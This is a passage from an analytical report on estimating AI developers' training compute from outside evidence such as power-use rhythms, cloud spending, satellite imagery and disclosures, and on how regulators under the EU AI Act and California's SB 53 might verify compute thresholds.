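
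Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary. Once later training makes up a large share of the total, a developer can't triple that training without nearly tripling the whole run. A nowcaster who predicts run size from capacity would then get the direction right again, but couldn't tell from capacity data when the change had happened.

### Anthropic's delayed run

Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run, from November 2026 to January 2027, is a good test of the outside signals because the company disclosed it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on November 30, when it could already have been under way for several weeks. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay was not a response to any incident and will last longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its safety work by January. Smaller-scale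 research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

If Amodei had said nothing, chip sales would not have revealed the delay, because Anthropic had ordered its computing capacity long before. Satellite images would have shown the same buildings and cooling equipment. Total electricity use would have fallen noticeably only if the chips reserved for the run had stood idle, and Anthropic had good reason to use them to serve customers or run experiments instead.

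Hiring data would hardly have changed either. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to alignment, security and safeguards. That is a big move for a research group, but all of them stayed with the same employer, and only a few might have updated their online profiles.

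The model's release date would be a very late clue. Anthropic has not said when the model will come out, so outsiders have no planned date to compare with the actual one. The company also released new models in September, October and November, all from earlier training, so anyone judging by its releases would have thought it was speeding up.

Even after the announcement, outsiders could not tell exactly what had changed. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and moved the compute to later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause, which may be right but relies on someone inside the company.

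The delay may also matter less than its length suggests. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that postponing one pretraining run by six weeks while R&D continues would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. If so, total research compute matters more to the pace of AI than the date of one run, and it is easier to estimate from outside.

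### Why training has a rhythm

Measuring the site's power use might have revealed the delay within minutes, because a large training run makes power use rise and fall about once a second.

The training run divides each batch of data among all its chips. The chips calculate at high power, then exchange results so that every copy of the model gets the same update. Their power use drops by around 30% during the exchange. No chip can start on the next batch until the exchange is over, so their power use rises and falls together.

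Inference uses the same chips, but different groups of servers don't run in sync. Requests arrive at random, and the software adds new ones and drops finished ones at every step. One group may be at peak load just as another finishes, so much of the variation in their combined load cancels out.

The difference grows with the number of chips. If the power use of N chips rises and falls together, the total swing is N times that of one chip. If each chip's power use varies independently, the total swing is only about √N times that of one chip. For 10,000 chips, the swing is 10,000 times one chip's in the first case and about 100 times in the second. The rhythm is weakest on a single chip, which has no others to exchange results with. On a busy Nvidia A100, it changed power use by only about 0.4%.

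### Following the rhythm

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a way to find this rhythm with a power meter on a site's main supply. The rhythm drifts, so a test for a steady frequency can't follow it for long. Every step waits for the slowest chip, and one overheating chip or congested cable can slow a whole run for seconds or hours.

They borrowed a solution from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves, where the signal also wanders. For a five-minute recording it works like this:

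1. Cut the recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, measure how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, and compare each with the median for that frame.
3. Find the path through the 36 frames that stays on the strongest frequencies, with a penalty each time it moves to a different one.

The penalty lets the path follow a slow drift but stops it from jumping between random peaks. The score is:

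score = (total strength along the path − total penalty) ÷ 36

Strength here is the natural logarithm of the ratio to the median. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold at about 0.91 so that only 1% of recordings without a large training run would exceed it. A path that stayed at one frequency would need to average about 2.5 times the median to reach the threshold. In one example, a recording of inference scored 0.73.

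The researchers tested the method on simulated data centers in which one job, either training or inference, used 90% of the computing power and eight small training jobs shared the rest. The tracker found the main training run in every recording when its rhythm was steady or drifted moderately, and in 96% of recordings with the largest drift tested. A simpler test for a fixed frequency found 98% of steady rhythms, but only 59% of those with a slight drift and 23% of those with a moderate one.

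At a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute window, a site doing only inference would set off about three false alarms a day, because a day has 288 windows. Training runs last for weeks, so a monitor can take time to gather more evidence. When Kimpson and colleagues combined all the windows in a day, only 3 of 2,000 simulated sites without a large run set off an alarm.

By the measure used for Flyorov's missing papers, a detection is 96 times as likely with a training run as without one. A single detection would raise the estimated probability of a training run from 20% to 96%, whereas a developer's silence about its compute barely changed it. But the factor of 96 applies only if the site resembles the simulation.

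### The meter

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaging over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. It fell to 32% when the meter took frequent readings but averaged each over a full second, because each average then covered about one whole cycle and the highs and lows cancelled out. Meters that filter out fast changes before sampling need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range of frequencies.

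This equipment is simple, and an inspector could clamp it around a supply cable. But somebody has to install it at the site and keep the operator from interfering with it. Public electricity data can't replace it, since even an hourly figure averages over roughly 3,600 cycles.

### How far to trust the simulation

Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a real data center. They based their simulated training on a model that Ko and Zhu published in 2025 for studying power grid stability. Ko and Zhu took the model's settings from published measurements and found that its results looked like public power traces. But they couldn't check the numbers against detailed recordings, because the owners of large data centers don't share them.

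The simulated inference is less well supported. Kimpson and colleagues built it from published descriptions of how the software schedules requests and never compared it with measured power use. The 1% false-alarm rate depends on this simulation, and it is too low if real inference is more regular than they assumed.

Some ordinary activities are regular enough to be mistaken for training. A company that runs a model over millions of documents overnight may process them in equal batches, with a pause between each. Servers that only read users' prompts, leaving other servers to write the answers, may work the same way. Scientific programs often repeat the same cycle of calculation and communication. When its workload varies, the A100's power control also produces a slow pulse of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second, within the range the tracker searches.

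At a site with such a load, an alarm would be almost certain whether or not anyone was training a model, so the factor of 96 would drop to about 1. Watching for longer would only make an observer more confident in the mistake. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of each site's known rhythms, but whoever compiles it would need access to the equipment.

An operator trying to hide a training run can lower the detection rate, but Kimpson and colleagues found that the most effective methods also required considerably more compute for the same result.

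Other researchers have measured real chips from much closer. Kimpson and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Gargiulo and Kulp, who clamped a very fast probe around the cables feeding a chip and distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. In another 2026 study, Rahman and Tajdari read a chip's own sensors once a second and identified training 98.2% of the time.

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* tested more strictly whether such results carry over to unfamiliar models. The researchers built a detector using only power readings from training Llama language models on a single chip. It classed training of Qwen, a different model family, as similar, and inference and the training of an image model as less similar. BERT, an older kind of language model that learns by filling in missing words, was close to the boundary. This suggests that the pattern is common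 to language model training in general, though a single chip in a laboratory is very different from a data center with 100,000 chips.

Detecting a rhythm would also leave much uncertainty about a run's size. The tracker compares each frequency with the rest of the same recording, so its score doesn't give the number of chips involved. The tracker could show when a run started and stopped, but in the 300-megawatt example, knowing the duration exactly would reduce the total error factor only from 3.6 to 3.2, because most of the error comes from not knowing what share of the site the run used.

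### Training at several sites

A single run can also use more than one site. Usually, each site holds a copy of the model and processes part of every batch, and the sites exchange results before the next batch starts. Google trained Gemini 2.5 this way across several nearby buildings. Nvidia has tested a similar approach on a model with 340 billion parameters, using two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

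Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works out how far a developer could take this. In its example, 23 sites in the eastern United States share a 10-gigawatt run over 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber. The model trains on 2,000 trillion tokens, in batches of 1.1 billion:

2,000 trillion ÷ 1.1 billion ≈ 1.8 million updates

100 days ÷ 1.8 million ≈ 4.8 seconds per update

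To keep the delay under 5%, the sites would have to exchange their results in about a quarter of a second. Light takes only about 24 milliseconds to cover that length of fiber, so the main requirement is enough cable. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the buildings.

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer one large campus when they can get enough power for it, because a single campus is simpler to run. But Microsoft has said it wants to link its large data centers for training, so nowcasters can't assume that each site has its own training run.

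An outsider who measured one of the 23 sites perfectly, but assumed it hosted the whole run, would underestimate the compute by a factor of about 23. In the 300-megawatt example, the site's full capacity set an upper limit on the run. With several sites, there is no such limit unless the outsider knows which buildings are working together. That is harder to work out when the sites are rented, because different companies may own them.

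The rhythm might help show that sites share a training run, because sites that wait for each other must update in step. If two fast meters in different states recorded the same drifting rhythm, that would be good evidence of a shared run. Kimpson and colleagues simulated only one site, so this idea remains untested. Their tracker also doesn't cover rhythms as slow as the one in Epoch AI's example, which has almost five seconds per update, so a monitor would need to search lower frequencies using longer frames.

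### Where training and inference mix

Reinforcement learning is harder for outsiders to classify than pretraining because much of it is inference. When the model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, the chips do the same kind of calculation as when it answers a customer. The attempts don't depend on each other, so a developer can spread them over many sites more easily than it can spread pretraining.

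Kimpson and colleagues simulated pretraining, fine-tuning and inference, but not reinforcement learning, in which a run can spend most of its time generating attempts. Their results therefore don't show how well a meter would detect such a run. This is a serious gap because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning also complicates the conversion from chips to FLOP, because it involves generating text, which uses a chip's arithmetic units less fully than pretraining does. Denain and Wu put utilization for reinforcement learning at 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix, so the figure is uncertain. If pretraining achieves 25% utilization and reinforcement learning 10%, a run that splits its chip time equally between them averages 17.5%. An outsider who assumed 25% throughout would overestimate the run's compute by a factor of about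 1.4.

Analysts also have to decide what to count as training compute. A developer may use a large model to write training material for a smaller one. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's training compute should then include the compute that went into the larger one. Two analysts with the same data could reasonably give different answers.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies publish audited figures on how they use their compute, which requires drawing these lines. They count the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning as internal inference, along with safety tests and the company's own coding agents. Within that category, they separate work that makes models more capable from work that doesn't. They admit there are many edge cases.

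Some of the compute that serves customers also contributes to training, because a company can later train on the conversations. The company may not yet have decided whether to train on an answer when the chips generate it. Larsen and Dean therefore propose that companies log every job's chip-hours and user, and whether its output feeds into training.

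## How can the signals be combined, and how would anyone check the result?

A nowcaster can combine several rough estimates of a developer's compute the way economists update a GDP estimate, by giving more weight to the more precise ones. Errors in these estimates tend to be proportional to the amount of compute, so the nowcaster tracks the natural logarithm of compute. A standard error of 0.17 in the logarithm means roughly 17% in either direction.

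The model has two equations:

log compute now = log compute earlier + usual growth + shock

reading = log compute on the reading's date + error

Dates matter because a leading developer's compute can quadruple in a year. Chip sales run ahead of working compute, by half a quarter to two quarters in Epoch AI's estimates. A cloud bill runs behind, because it reflects the average amount a company rented over the year. OpenAI's reported bill rose 2.4-fold, from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025. If spending grew steadily at that pace, its annual rate by the end of 2025 was:

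16.3 × ln 2.4 ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ 2.4) ≈ $24.5 billion

That is 50% more than the year's total, and the true rate was even higher if most of the growth came late in the year.

Without official figures to learn from, analysts have to use judgment to estimate the size of each error. To convert OpenAI's disclosed 1.9 gigawatts into chips, Epoch AI assumes a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power and a 10% chance that it meant total power. If it meant total power, the IT power would be lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. Epoch AI also allows for rounding of up to 50 megawatts and for OpenAI's figure being somewhat wrong. These choices are reasonable, but there is no set of past cases from which to calculate the 90%.

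### Two readings of OpenAI's compute

Epoch AI's estimate from power puts OpenAI at 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Its estimate from spending is 1.64 million, with an interval of 1.14 million to 2.41 million. A 90% interval is about 3.29 standard errors wide, so:

standard error from power = ln(2.19 ÷ 1.25) ÷ 3.29 ≈ 0.17

standard error from spending = ln(2.41 ÷ 1.14) ÷ 3.29 ≈ 0.23

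If the two errors are independent, the update rule gives:

weight on spending = 0.17² ÷ (0.17² + 0.23²) ≈ 0.35

new log estimate = ln 1.74 + 0.35 × (ln 1.64 − ln 1.74) ≈ 0.533, or 1.70 million

new standard error = √(0.17² × 0.23² ÷ (0.17² + 0.23²)) ≈ 0.14

The 90% interval would shrink to between 1.36 million and 2.13 million. That is a useful gain from one extra source, but the errors are probably not independent. Both estimates start from what OpenAI says about itself, and both probably leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. If those chips belong in the total, both estimates are too low.

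The analysts' choices can also link the two estimates. Epoch AI reads the 1.9 gigawatts as IT power partly because the other reading gives "a surprisingly low" figure of just over 1 million. If that figure looked low because OpenAI's spending implied a higher one, then the spending data influenced the power estimate before anyone compared the two.

Nobody has measured the correlation, which would require the true figure for many dates or companies. This table shows what different values would do:

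| Correlation between the errors | Best weight on spending | Standard error with the best weight | Standard error if the weight stays at 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

At a correlation of 0.7, the spending estimate adds almost nothing to the power estimate. A nowcaster who wrongly assumed the two were independent would report a standard error of 0.14, but the real one would be 0.18, slightly worse than with power alone.

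The close match at the end of 2025 was also partly luck. Two independent estimates with errors this large would come within 6% of each other only about one time in six. For the end of 2024, the same methods gave 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending, a gap of 32%. That gap is well within the error ranges, but it affects the growth estimates. OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold in 2025 according to the power estimates and 3.2-fold according to the spending estimates.

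### From the last disclosure to today

These figures describe December 2025, so a nowcaster who wants a current one has to use the growth equation. Suppose that OpenAI's compute grows fourfold in a typical year, with a 90% chance that the factor is between 2.7 and 6. The growth then has a standard error of about 0.24, and the projection for the end of 2026 is:

1.74 million × 4 ≈ 7.0 million

standard error = √(0.17² + 0.24²) ≈ 0.29

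The 90% interval runs from about 4.3 million to 11 million. Growth now contributes more uncertainty than the original power estimate, and its contribution increases each month without a new reading.

In May 2026 Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. If OpenAI added only GB200 chips, 5.5 gigawatts would mean about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If the nowcaster treated this as an independent reading with a standard error of 0.25, the estimate would move to 6.4 million and its standard error would fall to 0.19. But the forecasters may have extended the same growth trend, in which case the nowcaster would be counting it twice. A disclosure of OpenAI's actual capacity in 2026 would be far more useful.

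### Anthropic, where the readings disagree

In a memo to investors, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. But Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute that year, 42% as much as OpenAI. Epoch AI's main estimate, based on the power figure, is that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents, or 68% of OpenAI's total. This share is lower than Anthropic's share by power because Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which Anthropic uses, do less calculation per watt than Nvidia's newest chips.

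Epoch AI suggests several explanations for the low spending. Anthropic may have added most of its compute late in the year, or paid less for it by using Amazon's and Google's chips, or the two sources may have counted different things.

Later spending gives little support to the timing explanation. Anthropic's cloud bill grew 2.7-fold between 2024 and 2025. If it had kept growing steadily at that pace, the bill for the first quarter of 2026 would have been about $3.1 billion. The reported figure was around $3 billion, which shows little sign of an unusual surge at the end of 2025. If spending grew steadily at both companies, Anthropic's spending rate in December 2025 was still only 44% of OpenAI's.

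That leaves price as the main explanation. The figures above imply that OpenAI paid about $1.70 an hour for each H100-equivalent. Anthropic would have had to pay about $1.03, or 39% less. This is possible for a company that rents so many Trainium chips, though it would be a very low price.

Satellite evidence favors the higher estimate of Anthropic's compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Indiana campus, built for Anthropic, held 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that a site in Mississippi held about 200,000 more, which Anthropic probably used. At OpenAI's price, Anthropic's spending would have bought only about 720,000 H100-equivalents, which would leave about 50,000 for the Nvidia and Google chips it also rents. OpenAI is also unlikely to have exaggerated Anthropic's compute in the memo, since it had more reason to make a competitor look small to investors.

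The update rule alone would have handled this disagreement badly, because it narrows the error by the same amount whether or not the two readings agree. Combining 1.19 million and 720,000, with standard errors of 0.22 and 0.23, gives about 940,000 with a standard error of 0.16. A gap this large would occur by chance about one time in nine, so it doesn't prove that either reading is wrong, but it is a good reason to look for a third source before averaging.

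Switching between sources can also distort growth estimates. Nobody has disclosed Anthropic's power capacity for 2024, so Epoch AI estimated that year from spending and got 209,000 H100-equivalents. The figure for 2025 is 1.19 million, which suggests 5.7-fold growth in a year. An estimate based on spending at OpenAI's price would put the growth at about 3.5-fold, so some of the apparent growth may come from the change of method.

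### What could serve as ground truth?

The best evidence comes from companies, but they choose what to disclose and how to define it. OpenAI disclosed its gigawatts directly, but it is still uncertain whether the figure includes cooling or Microsoft's chips. Including Microsoft's chips could change the total by more than the standard error of the power estimate. Any check therefore has to start by defining exactly which compute it covers.

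Companies can be penalized for false statements in regulatory filings, but the filings can still be vague. Nvidia's annual report states that "one AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting Nvidia chips from cloud providers. This is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. Companies often disclose customers that provide over 10% of revenue, but Nvidia's wording doesn't establish that OpenAI passed that level. The disclosure is about as consistent with an estimate of 1 million H100-equivalents as with one of 2 million.

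Technical reports, when they exist, are the most useful for single training runs. The developers that publish them usually also release their models openly, so the reports cover few of the largest runs.

An outsider may also see the evidence but be unable to publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found the most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing. Even inside the company, much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

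### How good have past estimates been?

The ideal test would compare many outside estimates of training compute with the true figures that developers disclosed later. Almost no such comparisons are possible for the largest closed models, because developers rarely disclose the figure even years later. OpenAI has still not published one for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023.

For chips and power, more estimates can be compared with disclosures. Epoch AI's first estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips was 79% above the number that Amazon's disclosure supported. Its count of Nvidia's Blackwell chips was 15% too low, and the cooling visible at Colossus 2 implied 16% less power than SpaceX's later filing did. The typical error of these three, as a root mean square of the logarithms, is 0.36, or about twice the standard error of the OpenAI estimate. Three cases are too few for a firm conclusion,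 and Trainium2 accounts for most of the combined error. Still, they cover only the easier steps of the calculation, before anyone has to guess utilization or the share of chips that a run uses.

A comparison between two models is easier to check than an absolute figure. In September 2025 Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Fourteen months later OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which is relevant to that conclusion. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while GPT-4.5 scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5.

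This fits Epoch AI's account. Training methods tend to improve, so when a later model predicts text worse than an earlier one, the most likely reason is that its developer used less compute on pretraining. Another possible reason is that the developer wanted a model that was cheap to run, so it trained a small one for a very long time, which can take as much compute as training a larger model to a lower loss. The record also leaves out reinforcement learning, so it can't confirm the comparison of total training compute.

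### What OpenAI's loss record reveals about compute

Pachocki published the record to support shared safety limits, not to check estimates of compute. It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. The measure is log-perplexity, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the whole text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

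This makes the slopes that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted for METR easier to interpret. A fall of 0.022 a year means that the typical probability of the correct token rose by about 2% a year. After February 2026 the fall was 0.156 a year, which means that the probability rose by about 17% a year. The line plots models by release date, so the training behind the bend happened some months earlier.

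To convert a fall in loss into compute, an outsider would need a scaling law, a formula fitted to experiments that relates the two:

loss = floor + constant × compute^(−exponent)

The floor is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. If nothing but compute changed between two models, then:

compute ratio = (old distance from floor ÷ new distance from floor)^(1 ÷ exponent)

Suppose that loss falls by 0.1. The table shows how much more compute this would require under different assumptions, which are illustrative:

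| Distance from the floor | Exponent of 0.15 | Exponent of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| From 1.0 to 0.9 | 2 times | 8 times |
| From 0.5 to 0.4 | 4 times | 87 times |

OpenAI hasn't published the floor or the exponent for its code sample, so the same fall in loss could mean twice as much compute or almost 90 times as much. Raschka wished the chart showed training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would have made it far more useful for nowcasting.

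Even with a known scaling law, training data and recipes change as well as compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of the public training recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Multiplied together, these give a reduction of about 44 times in six years, or nearly half each year. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about one fifty-millionth of Grok 4's training compute, so the reduction for the largest models could be quite different. They also had to compare the models by benchmark scores, because loss isn't a fair comparison between models trained on different data.

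Because OpenAI's sample consists of code, a developer could also lower the loss on it by including more code in the training data, without using more compute.

The measurement may also be unreliable. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the whole text equally well would have an 11% higher loss per token, which could hide some real progress after GPT-4. The researcher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artifact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this explanation but notes that OpenAI admits its sample is small.

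Any of these causes, or several at once, could have produced the steep fall in 2026. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and began using compute it already had. In that account, training compute jumped, but OpenAI's total capacity would not necessarily have done so.

OpenAI's record supports part of this. Its pretraining loss barely changed over roughly two years in which its disclosed compute capacity grew 17-fold. A nowcaster who used loss to estimate capacity would have missed one of the fastest expansions in the industry.

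Much of that compute went to research, serving customers and reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning produced much of the difference, and a measure of pretraining can't show how much compute that reinforcement learning took.

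A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, thinks loss is a better basis for safety limits than compute, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. That is a good argument for publishing loss, but the same efficiency gains make published loss figures a poor test of compute estimates.

### Why disclosed cases may be the easy ones

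A nowcaster who did well on every disclosed case could still do badly on a secret one, because companies that disclose usually leave plenty of other evidence. They tend to disclose when they are proud of a number, are selling shares or have released the model openly. Outside estimates of the American warhead total were much better than those of the Soviet total partly for the same reason.

Epoch AI's 90% intervals already show the same difference, extending only about 3% either way for CoreWeave but spanning a factor of 2.5 for Google DeepMind. Someone who judged the method by its results on CoreWeave would be far too confident in its estimates even for DeepMind, which isn't hiding.

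As a partial remedy, an analyst could set aside the power figures that OpenAI disclosed and estimate its compute from the remaining evidence. For the end of 2024, an estimate from spending alone would have been 32% higher than the one from power. The analyst could then drop the spending figures too, since journalists might not obtain them for a more careful company, and see how much the estimate changes. This would give a more realistic error range for a company that simply discloses little. The range still wouldn't cover a company that hides its training by splitting it between rented sites or buying chips through intermediaries, because OpenAI has done nothing to mislead the analyst.

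### Recording estimates in advance

Analysts can easily improve an old estimate once they know the answer, often without meaning to. When Epoch AI adjusted its Hopper prices in light of Nvidia's figure, for example, the estimate improved but could no longer be tested against that figure. A fair test requires a dated public record that nobody changes afterward, stating the estimate, its interval and the exact quantity being estimated.

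When a true figure appears, a scoring rule can judge the estimate and its stated uncertainty together. A standard one, with lower scores being better, is:

score = ln(standard error) + (ln true figure − ln estimate)² ÷ (2 × standard error²)

The table applies it to two of the estimates of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, for two possible true figures:

| True figure | Combined estimate: 1.70 million, standard error 0.14 | Power alone: 1.74 million, standard error 0.17 |
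|---|---|---|
| 1.7 million | −1.97 | −1.76 |
| 2.2 million | −0.27 | −0.82 |

The combined estimate scores 0.21 better if it is almost exactly right, but 0.55 worse if the true figure is 2.2 million. A nowcaster who ignored correlated errors to report a narrower interval would eventually score worse as a result.

Each estimate should also be compared with a simple rule that takes almost no work to apply, such as assuming that the previous year's growth rate will continue. OpenAI's compute grew 3.7-fold in 2024, from 103,000 to 384,000 H100-equivalents. Assuming the same growth for 2025 would have given a prediction of 1.43 million, which is 18%, or a little more than one standard error, below Epoch AI's estimate from power.

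The main obstacle to checking the estimates is the small number of disclosed figures to compare them with. Suppose an analyst's 90% intervals contain the true figure only 70% of the time. Over ten disclosures, there is still a 15% chance that at least nine intervals will contain the true figure, making the analyst look well calibrated. Epoch AI's estimates cover five developers, most of which disclose little, so ten true figures could take years to arrive. The results also wouldn't be independent. If Epoch AI has misjudged how long chips take to install, its estimates for several companies will be wrong in the same direction.

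An auditor with access like METR's could speed this up by reporting, for example, that four of five intervals contained the true figure, without naming the company whose figure fell outside. Publishing each estimate's exact error would reveal the true figure, because anyone could add the error back to the estimate. The developers would have to agree to such a report, and a company hiding a training run would have good reason to refuse.

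## Could a government use such an estimate to find a hidden training run?

Outside analysts rely on what developers choose to publish, but a government can require disclosure. The European Union and California already have laws that apply once a model's training passes a set amount of compute. Outside estimates could help officials enforce these laws, but how much would depend on whether the officials want to follow the whole industry, check one developer's disclosures, or find an undeclared data center.

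### Rules that depend on training compute

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. A general-purpose model trained with more than that presumably matches the most advanced models, and so poses "systemic risk", according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Steptoe notes that notice may be due before training ends, because developers plan their compute in advance. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the Commission can also designate an undeclared model as posing systemic risk if it learns of one.

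These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, as the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) shows. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

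California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The report must include details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but it does not have to include the training compute.

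Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They send California's Office of Emergency Services another summary, normally every three months, covering risks from using models inside the company. Developers don't have to disclose in any of these reports that a training run has started or how large it is.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reports that SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. Congress could still override all three. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a proposal to do so.

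The treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is much stricter. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would cover new runs as large as the one for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

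No government has adopted this treaty, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not exist. According to Stanciuc (2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*), leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called in September 2026 for compulsory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body. The US government opposes international regulation of AI (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

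### How big a site would break each rule?

The table reverses the power-to-FLOP formula to show how large a site a developer would need to reach each threshold. It assumes GB200 chips running for 90 days at 20% of their 8-bit peak.

| Training compute | Where the figure comes from | GB200 chips | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban in the proposed treaty | 130 | 0.3 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | 1,300 | 2.7 MW |
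| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53 | 13,000 | 27 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Grok 4's training run | 64,000 | 134 MW |

A developer willing to train for longer could use a smaller site. A training run in a 10-megawatt building full of GB200s would pass the EU threshold in a little over three weeks and California's in about eight months.

### Following the trend

Officials who only want to know how fast training is growing can tolerate large errors. If an analyst's estimates are always 1.7 times too high, the estimated growth rate is still correct. If the largest runs quadruple in size every year, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two is off by only six months of growth.

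Such an estimate is good enough for some decisions. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology has to recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model. By law, it must prefer definitions that people other than the developer can verify. A rough estimate of how many models have passed 10²⁶ FLOP could help the department decide whether to recommend a change, though a model close to that threshold would remain hard to classify.

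### Checking what a developer has declared

Checking one developer's figure requires a better estimate, because errors no longer cancel out. In the 300-megawatt example, the 80% range extended by a factor of 3.6 in either direction. With errors that large, an official could be 95% confident that a run had passed 10²⁵ FLOP only if the central estimate was at least 5.2 × 10²⁵. If a developer had used two or three times the threshold but denied passing it, the official usually couldn't show otherwise with that confidence.

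A central estimate of 1.4 × 10²⁵ would be enough if officials could reduce the standard error to 20%, but they would need the developer's own records to do that.

A declaration also gives officials something to test. Suppose a developer tells the Commission that it ran 10,000 GB200s for 60 days and used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold:

utilization = 8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 5 × 10¹⁵ × 5.2 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 3%

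Reflection AI reached about 9% of peak 8-bit throughput when training its first openly released model, despite all its failures. A figure of 3% wouldn't prove that a developer was lying, but it would be a good reason to ask for the logs.

But a developer that considers itself below the threshold doesn't have to file a notice. In November 2026, three civil society groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers say about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The EU has few people to do this. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

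### Finding a site that nobody has declared

Searching for an undeclared site is even harder, because officials have no figure from a developer to test and don't know which building to look at. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how the evidence changes as a site gets smaller, assuming each H100-equivalent draws about one kilowatt.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but its computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building looks unusual from above.

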